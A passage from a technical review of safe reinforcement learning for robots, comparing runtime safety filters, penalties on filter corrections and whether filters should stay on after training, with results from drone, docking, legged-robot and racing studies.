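Hamilton and colleagues got their most consistent results from agents that trained without a filter and were penalized directly for speeding. Four groups of these agents docked between 68% and 93% of the time in unfiltered two-dimensional tests, with about one speeding step per episode. The groups apparently trained the same way, so their spread shows that ten seeds are too few for small differences in docking success to be meaningful.

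PPO agents that recorded the executed action as their own did worst. They kept the pendulum upright for all 200 steps with the filter, but for only 65 on average without it. In docking, they almost never succeeded with or without the filter. This failure is expected when an on-policy algorithm trains on actions its policy didn't choose.

### Penalising what would have happened

The same change in an action can matter a great deal in one state and hardly at all in another, so a correction's size doesn't directly measure danger. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents S-3PO, a method that uses a simulator to calculate the next state for both the proposed action and the executed action, then compares how dangerous the two states are. The difference is called the "imaginary cost" because the robot never enters the more dangerous state.

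For a proposal of 1.8 m/s at p = 0.8, the imaginary cost is 0.08 m, equal to the shortfall in Kushwaha and Biron's actor penalty. Kushwaha and Biron differentiate the shortfall with respect to the action, while S-3PO treats it as a separate cost that accumulates over an episode, much like a negative reward.

S-3PO also has no fixed penalty weight. It updates the policy to raise the return while keeping the expected value of the largest imaginary cost in an episode at zero. Using the largest cost instead of the average prevents many safe steps from diluting the cost of one dangerous proposal.

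Sun and colleagues prove that a policy starting in a safe state has no imaginary cost with the filter on exactly when it causes no violation with the filter off. If the filter never intervenes, the run is the same with or without it, so a policy with no imaginary cost causes no violation when the filter is off. The converse requires a filter that, like theirs, leaves every action alone as long as the next state is safe. The proof also assumes deterministic dynamics and a perfect model, and it requires the imaginary cost to be zero in every episode, whereas training controls only an expected value.

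The experiments tested S-3PO on simulated robots, including a point robot, a three-link swimmer and a four-legged "ant", that had to reach goals while avoiding obstacles or marked areas. After every 30,000 training steps, the policy ran for 10,000 steps without the filter. S-3PO had no violations in training, and its unfiltered cost came close to zero, below that of several algorithms that train with safety constraints but no filter. The filter also came to intervene rarely, while the same filter kept intervening for a learner trained without the imaginary cost. Each unfiltered test covers only about ten full-length episodes, so a test without violations can't rule out occasional failures.

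In one task, a point robot had to avoid four marked areas. Replacing the imaginary cost with one based on the size of the correction raised the policy's rate of violations with the filter off. This result supports basing the cost on danger rather than on the size of the correction, but it comes from a single task.

### Interventions that end the episode

SAILR, the method of Wagener and colleagues, penalizes each intervention with a reward of −1 and also ends the learner's episode, so the learner can't collect any reward that the intervention made possible.

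SAILR's filter intervenes when the risk of the proposed action exceeds the risk of switching immediately to the backup policy by more than a threshold η (not the η of the barrier condition). In a state where the backup is likely to fail anyway, the filter lets the learner act, because handing over control would not help. A rule based only on the risk of the proposed action would block every action there.

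For the trained policy without the filter, they prove that

chance of failure ≤ backup's estimated chance of failure + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

where σ allows for errors in the risk estimate, γ is the discount factor and ε is how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible in the shortened task. The thresholds have to be very small for this to be useful. Suppose that the backup fails 1% of the time, the risk estimate is exact, η is 0.001, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.05. The bound is then 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.05, or 16%.

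The policy can also earn a lower return if the filter would have interrupted the best policy. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, each percentage point in the chance of such an interruption can lower the return by up to 2 points, out of a maximum of 100.

These guarantees require that in every state where the filter might intervene, at least one action would avoid the intervention. An experiment with a simulated half-cheetah shows what can happen when this requirement isn't met. The robot earned reward for running fast but had to keep one part of its body within a certain height range. Wagener and colleagues tried a simple filter that predicted the height after the next action, and others that planned several steps ahead. With every filter, an intervention reset the robot.

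The simple filter allowed no violations during training, but policies trained with it were consistently unsafe when they ran without it. The planning filters produced policies that were consistently safe. The researchers think the simple filter sometimes left the learner with no acceptable action, because a body part already moving fast toward the limit may be impossible to stop within one step. The reset rescued the robot from this situation during training, but nothing did once the filter was off. The learner lost only 1 point when the reset happened, after possibly many steps of good reward.

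### Where the results agree

Training with a filter and no penalty worked worst in tasks that reward the learner for going near or past the safety limit. This was true of the navigating robot and the docking spacecraft, and the drone flying an oversized figure-eight had the same trouble when its penalty was very small. In the pendulum task, by contrast, the most rewarding behaviour is to keep the pendulum upright, far from the limit, and Hamilton and colleagues' filtered agents almost never let it fall in unfiltered tests, even without a penalty. The exceptions were the PPO agents that recorded executed actions.

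The studies also all show that a heavy enough penalty can remove most of a policy's dependence on the filter. But in unfiltered tests, policies trained with a penalty and no filter did about as well as those trained with both, in docking and in the navigation task without disturbances. Much of the argument for training with a filter is therefore that it prevents damage during training.

Almost all of this evidence is about penalties in the reward or in a separate cost. Markgraf and colleagues compared reward penalties with terms in the actor's loss, but only with the filter on. Kushwaha and Biron didn't test their actor penalty with the filter off.

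Gadipudi and colleagues came closest to testing an actor-side term without the filter. They trained policies behind a filter, with and without their imitation loss. Without the loss, policies trained with SAC collided in 98.3% of unfiltered episodes, and policies trained with implicit Q-learning, which never evaluates the critic on unsafe proposals, collided in 8.0%. With the loss, neither kind of policy collided in the setting it was trained in.

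So a term in the actor's loss can make a policy much safer when its filter is off. The choice of learning algorithm also had a large effect, accounting for the drop from 98.3% to 8.0%. This is a reason for caution about KCBF-SAC, which uses SAC and evaluates its critic at unfiltered proposals.

Imitation differs from an actor penalty in two ways that could affect the result. First, it trains the actor in dangerous states that a filtered robot rarely visits, while the penalty uses states from the replay buffer. Second, it gives the actor a specific action to copy that also leads toward the goal, while the penalty acts only on unsafe proposals and moves them no further than the limit.

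To compare the effects of an actor penalty and a reward penalty, researchers would have to train the same algorithm behind the same filter with each one, then test both policies without the filter. They would also have to choose each penalty's weight from unfiltered tests, because the penalty weight that worked best for the drone with the filter on produced a policy that could hardly fly without it.

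## Whether the filter should stay on after training

A policy trained with a heavy enough penalty may rarely fail without its filter, so engineers must decide whether the filter is still worth running. Some researchers keep the filter and see no need for a penalty, some use a penalty so that they can remove the filter, and some want both.

### Keeping the filter without a penalty

The argument for relying on the filter alone starts with the point that a valid filter would prevent even rare catastrophes. Oh and colleagues consider failures that must never happen, and they object to methods that only limit the expected number of violations, because a low average still allows such a failure.

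They also prove that a perfect filter doesn't lower the best achievable return. Engineers can build the filter once and use it for any number of tasks, provided that the robot's dynamics and the set of failure states stay the same. If all of this holds, a penalty on unsafe proposals only adds another weight to tune.

*Turning Safety into Competence* applies the argument to competing robots. Two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

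In the first of two training stages, a safety critic and a fallback policy learn to protect the robot from an opponent that tries to make it fail. Together they form the filter. When a task policy proposes an action, the filter searches for the closest action that the safety critic accepts, and uses the fallback policy if it finds none. In the second stage, the task policies train behind this filter, against each other and against earlier versions of themselves. The reward has no term for the filter's corrections. The filter stays on at deployment.

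The aim is a policy with low exploitability, meaning that even the opponent best suited to beating it gains little over a fair result. For two robots with perfect filters, the researchers prove that if neither can do better in the filtered game by changing its policy, neither can do better in the real game by switching to another safe policy. A perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so any such improvement would also have been available in the filtered game. The proof doesn't cover opponents that play unsafely.

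The researchers compared their policies with four kinds that trained without a filter but with some other deterrent against violations. They tested each of these as trained, and again with the filter added. Besides the symmetric game, they used an attack-and-defence game in which one robot has to reach a line within a time limit. The table gives the share of games each policy won and the share in which it broke no safety rule:

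| Training | Filter in test | Symmetric: won | Symmetric: safe | Attack/defence: won | Attack/defence: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter | Yes | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | No | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Episode ends at a violation | Yes | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | No | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
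| Fixed penalty for violations | Yes | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
| Adaptive penalty for violations | No | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Adaptive penalty for violations | Yes | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |
| CPO | No | 37.6% | 65.3% | 22.3% | 46.9% |
| CPO | Yes | 40.5% | 84.3% | 30.6% | 71.4% |

The policies trained behind the filter won the most games of both kinds. In the symmetric game, their strongest opponent's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 11 percentage points, compared with 54 to 75 points for the strongest opponents of the other policies. An opponent trained specifically to beat them might do better, so these figures may understate how exploitable the policies are.

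Adding the filter only at test time worked much less well. In the symmetric game, it made all four kinds of policy safer but hardly changed how often they won. In the attack-and-defence game, it lowered three of the four win rates by 10 to 22 points, and the policy whose win rate fell most became no safer. The researchers explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions, which the filter keeps interrupting, while policies trained behind it learn to work with it. They don't report how often the filter intervened, and they didn't train a version with a penalty on corrections. Their results support training behind the filter, but they don't show that a penalty would be useless.

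A real robot then played ten rounds in each role against a human. It scored in seven rounds as attacker and held the human off in seven as defender. The best of the four unfiltered policies scored in five rounds and held the human off in six.

### When the filter is imperfect

Even with the filter on, the robot broke a safety rule in 10% to 12% of the simulated games and in 3 of the 20 rounds against the human. The filter consists of trained networks, so it comes with no proof of safety, and the researchers leave open what can be guaranteed when a filter is imperfect. A robot that breaks a safety rule loses this game, which partly compensates for the filter's flaws because the reward discourages unsafe actions that the filter lets through. If a task's reward ignored failures, the actor could learn to exploit gaps in the filter.

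Reusing one filter for many tasks can also be difficult. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026), a study of robots that handle used batteries, a safety margin chosen for one payload sometimes needed retuning for another. This is consistent with Oh and colleagues, who require the dynamics and failure states to stay the same, because picking up a different object may break that condition.

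### Policies that press against the filter

A policy that doesn't account for its filter may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe the resulting oscillation, known as chattering. Suppose the robot at the wall always proposes 1.8 m/s, and its filter backs it away at 1 m/s whenever the proposal would carry it past the wall. Starting from 0.8 m, the robot moves to 0.98, 0.88, 0.78, 0.96, 0.86, 0.76 m and so on, without hitting the wall or settling.

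Penalising corrections reduced this problem on their drones. They measured how much the commands varied during a flight with the filter on:

| Training | Penalty weight | Simulated drone | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | – | 16.4 | 237 |
| With filter | 0.1 | 9.4 | 235 |
| With filter | 1 | 7.5 | 200 |
| With filter | 10 | 3.8 | 154 |

The two drones use different commands, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. On the real drone, training behind the filter with a very small penalty made almost no difference, while a larger penalty made the flight clearly smoother. A penalty can therefore be useful even if the filter will always stay on.

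Changing the filter can also help. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that chattering decreased for every policy when the filter considered the policy's next two proposed actions instead of one. The safe action closest to the proposal is also not always the best replacement. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) examines robot arms that learn from demonstrations. A barrier-function filter often pushed them into states unlike those in the training data, from which they struggled to recover. A filter that slowed the robot down along its planned path had a 51% higher success rate in simulation. In the battery study, minimal corrections could leave the payload close to the hazard. Moving the payload away was safer, and minimal corrections had no measurable advantage in task success.

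### Tuning the controller and the filter together

A filter can also bring a robot to a permanent stop. Suppose the goal is directly behind a round obstacle and the controller steers the robot straight toward the goal. At the obstacle's edge, all of the robot's velocity points into the obstacle, so the filter removes it and the robot stops. If a small sideways displacement grows, the robot slides around the obstacle. If the displacement shrinks, the stopping point is stable, and robots from a region of starting positions get stuck there.

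Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, remove stable stopping points by tuning the controller and the filter together. They adjust:

- the controller's gains, which set how strongly it responds to its distance from the goal in each direction;
- the rate α at which the barrier function h may fall;
- the weights that determine which parts of an action the filter prefers to change.

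Each update simulates the filtered robot from 512 random starting points and aims to reduce its distance from the goal, both along the way and at the end. The updates are restricted so that the controller would always reach the goal if there were no obstacles. The barrier function stays fixed, so tuning can't improve performance by redefining which states are safe.

In a scene with five elliptical obstacles, the original controller and filter had three stable stopping points. After tuning, all remaining stopping points were unstable, and the robot reached the goal from every sampled start. With a linear controller and a single round obstacle, at least one stopping point has to remain, so an unstable one is the best possible outcome.

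A correction penalty discourages interventions, but with this method even a large correction is acceptable if the filtered robot still gets where it should. However, Chen and colleagues tested it only on point robots that move in a plane, set their velocity directly, and have no speed limit. These robots can meet the safety condition with any positive α. A robot that needs room to brake might be unable to meet it if α were too large, so tuning α would also have to take the motors' limits into account.

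### Removing the filter

Yang and colleagues argue for removing the filter from humanoid robots because it has to run at every step on limited on-board computing power, and it relies on state estimates that sensor noise makes inaccurate. A policy can train on noisy observations and learn to respond to them safely, after which it no longer needs the filter.

Saving computation is a weak reason to remove Yang and colleagues' filter after training, because its closed-form solution takes a handful of arithmetic operations, far fewer than the policy network. Even the learned filter in *Turning Safety into Competence*, which searches at every step, ran on the robot's own computer 50 times a second, the same rate as Yang and colleagues' policy. The argument is stronger for predictive filters with long horizons and for robot teams whose filter needs data from every member.

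The policy uses the same sensors as the filter, so noise affects it too. But a simple filter treats each estimate as exact, while Yang and colleagues' policy receives the last five observations, so it can learn to average out some of the noise and act more cautiously when the readings are unclear.

A filter can allow for noise if the size of the error is known. If the robot's measured position may be off by 2 cm, the filter can add 2 cm to each measurement before calculating the limit. The robot then never exceeds the true limit, though it may stop up to 4 cm short of the wall. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) uses a related method for small drones with unreliable satellite navigation, giving the policy a worst-case estimate of the surrounding traffic. As a result, the drones slow down earlier and more often, even when they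 don't need to.

The best reason to remove a filter is that the robot can't measure what the filter needs. Without a filter, Yang and colleagues' humanoid climbed stairs it couldn't see. A filter could not have calculated the distance to the next riser, which the simulator had supplied during training.

### How much testing an unfiltered policy needs

Without a proof, engineers can establish that an unfiltered policy is safe only by testing it. For example, *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* trains a network to copy an expert controller in simulated car racing. After each imitation step, up to eight more steps pull the network's actions toward the filter's corrected versions. After training, the network drives without the filter.

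The policy broke the safety limits in 7 of 720 episodes, or 1%, compared with 15% for plain imitation. Adding a weighted penalty to the imitation loss lowered the violation rate to 5.8% at the best weight. Copying the actions of an expert with a filter gave a rate of 6.7%, so training on safe examples alone didn't prevent violations.

The expert with its filter on had no violations in 120 episodes. But a driver that commits a violation in 1% of episodes would also have none in 120 about 30% of the time, so this doesn't show that the filtered expert is safer. The paper's guarantees apply only to states in the training data, and the paper calls a runtime filter "a sensible fallback".

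Rarer failures take much more testing to rule out. It takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes. Retraining the policy or changing its working conditions means testing it again. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing the filter, even after training with a penalty. Their simulated drones all broke constraints without it.

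A filter based on a proof reduces the testing needed, but only if its model is correct, and checking the model also takes testing. A learned filter needs much the same testing as a learned policy.

### Changing a constraint after training

A filter also makes it easier to change the rules. If the robot must stay behind p = 0.7 instead of p = 1, replacing h = 1 − p with h = 0.7 − p changes the limit from 5(1 − p) to 5(0.7 − p). If the robot is already at p = 0.8, the new limit is −0.5 m/s, so the filter makes it reverse. The robot halves its distance to the permitted area at each step.

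A policy trained with the old limit doesn't adjust to the change. At p = 0.8 it may still propose 1.0 m/s, and engineers can't correct this by editing one number in its weights. Without a filter, they have to retrain the policy. A filter makes the robot follow the new rule, but it has to correct the policy constantly until someone retrains it. A penalty that made interventions rare under the old rule may lose its benefit as soon as the rule changes.

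This objection doesn't apply to every change. Yang and colleagues' humanoid locates obstacles with a camera, so it can respond to one in a new place. The limit could also be an input, if training covered many different limits. But the policy can't follow a rule that its inputs don't describe.

Changing a filter can also be hard. The robot on the line can reverse instantly, so moving the boundary causes no trouble. For a robot with momentum, the new boundary also changes which states leave enough room to brake, and engineers may have to recompute the safe set. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) trains a filter that accepts new constraints while it runs. The user supplies an image of a situation to avoid, and the filter steers the robot away from similar situations. The filter trains inside a learned world model that treats any image as a possible constraint. In tests with a robot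 arm, it adapted to new constraints without reducing performance.

### Using both

Kushwaha and Biron combine a penalty with a filter that stays on, which looks like two layers of protection. If the actor proposes an unsafe action in 1% of episodes and the filter misses 1% of those, one episode in 10,000 should fail.

That calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently, but the penalty and the filter usually rely on the same definition of a safe action. Suppose the wall is really at p = 0.9 and the barrier function puts it at 1. At p = 0.8, the filter allows 1.0 m/s, which takes the robot to the wall in one step, and the next step can take it into the wall. The penalty is zero for both actions, so training doesn't discourage them, and the filter doesn't change them. If errors like this affect even 0.5% of episodes, the failure rate is at least 50 times the calculated rate.

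An error in the model likewise affects both the penalty and the filter when they share that model, as happened with Kushwaha and Biron's poor model on HalfCheetah.

The actor and the filter don't share every weakness. The penalty can use exact positions from a simulator during training, while the filter uses measured positions at deployment. A sensor that fails later doesn't change what the actor has learned, although it may give the actor bad inputs. The reward can also add information that the barrier function lacks. If the simulator has the wall in the right place and crashes reduce the reward, the actor can learn to stop at 0.9 even though the barrier function is wrong.

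Engineers can make the layers more independent by giving them different information, for example by penalising actual collisions in training or giving the filter its own distance sensor. The drone study, *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, suggests combining a runtime filter with training against deliberately misleading inputs. The training would improve how the policy reacts to danger it perceives, and the filter would help it perceive danger when navigation is poor. The researchers expect the two to complement each other but have not tested them together.

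### When the filter rarely intervenes

A successful penalty can make a faulty filter harder to notice. Suppose a software error makes the filter miss one unsafe proposal in five. If the actor makes 100 unsafe proposals an hour, the filter misses about 20 of them, and engineers will probably notice on the first day. If the penalty reduces unsafe proposals to one every 100 hours, the first miss comes after 500 hours on average.

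The second robot is much safer. But its engineers may wrongly believe that the filter works and rely on it when they install a new policy or change the task. To show with 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than 1% of unsafe proposals, they need to see it catch about 300 in a row. That takes three hours with the first robot and 30,000 hours with the second, which makes far fewer unsafe proposals.

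They can get this evidence faster by testing the filter separately with deliberately unsafe commands, in a simulator or on a slow-moving robot. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* notes that a filter may look good in a comparison only because the policy never approached the hazard, so researchers should report the path the robot took.

Engineers can also check the filter's assumptions while it runs. *Physical AI* recommends monitoring how recent the sensor data are, how uncertain the state estimate is, how well the model predicts the robot's motion, and whether a feasible command exists. Kushwaha and Biron advise comparing the model's actual errors with the margin ρ. These checks produce data at every step, even if the filter never intervenes. They could still miss the misplaced wall, because the model would predict the robot's motion correctly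 until the crash. Finding that error requires measuring the wall's position separately.

Rare interventions make monitoring easier. If a filter that normally intervenes once a month suddenly intervenes every hour, something about the policy or its surroundings has probably changed. The same change would be hard to spot if the filter already intervened constantly.

### What the choice depends on

Where failures have a price, the filter is worth keeping if

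(failure rate without it − failure rate with it) × cost of a failure > cost of running it.

In the racing experiments, adding the filter slowed the expert by about 0.05 seconds per lap, or 0.6 seconds over a 12-lap episode. The trained network committed violations in 1% of episodes. If the filter slowed the network equally and prevented all of these violations, it would be worth using whenever avoiding one violation justified losing more than about a minute. That may or may not be true for a model car, but it clearly is for a car with a person inside.

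The failure rate with the filter on depends on the filter's quality, and engineers have to measure it for the policy they will use. A filter that causes stalls or badly timed corrections can do more harm than good, as the attack-and-defence results show. Running the filter also lowers performance and requires extra sensors and computing time.

Both failure rates can change if deployment differs from training. A filter built from equations doesn't depend on the layouts the policy saw in training, so it can help in an unfamiliar building if the robot can sense the obstacles. But a heavier payload or a slippery floor may make the filter's model wrong, and a policy trained with many variations of the dynamics might then cope better than the filter.

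Whether to add a penalty is a separate decision from whether to keep the filter. A policy that will run without a filter needs to learn which actions are unsafe from a penalty on its proposals or on actual failures. If the filter stays on, a penalty is worth adding when it makes the filtered robot smoother or more successful, or when engineers want some protection in case the filter fails. They should choose the penalty's weight to suit that purpose.
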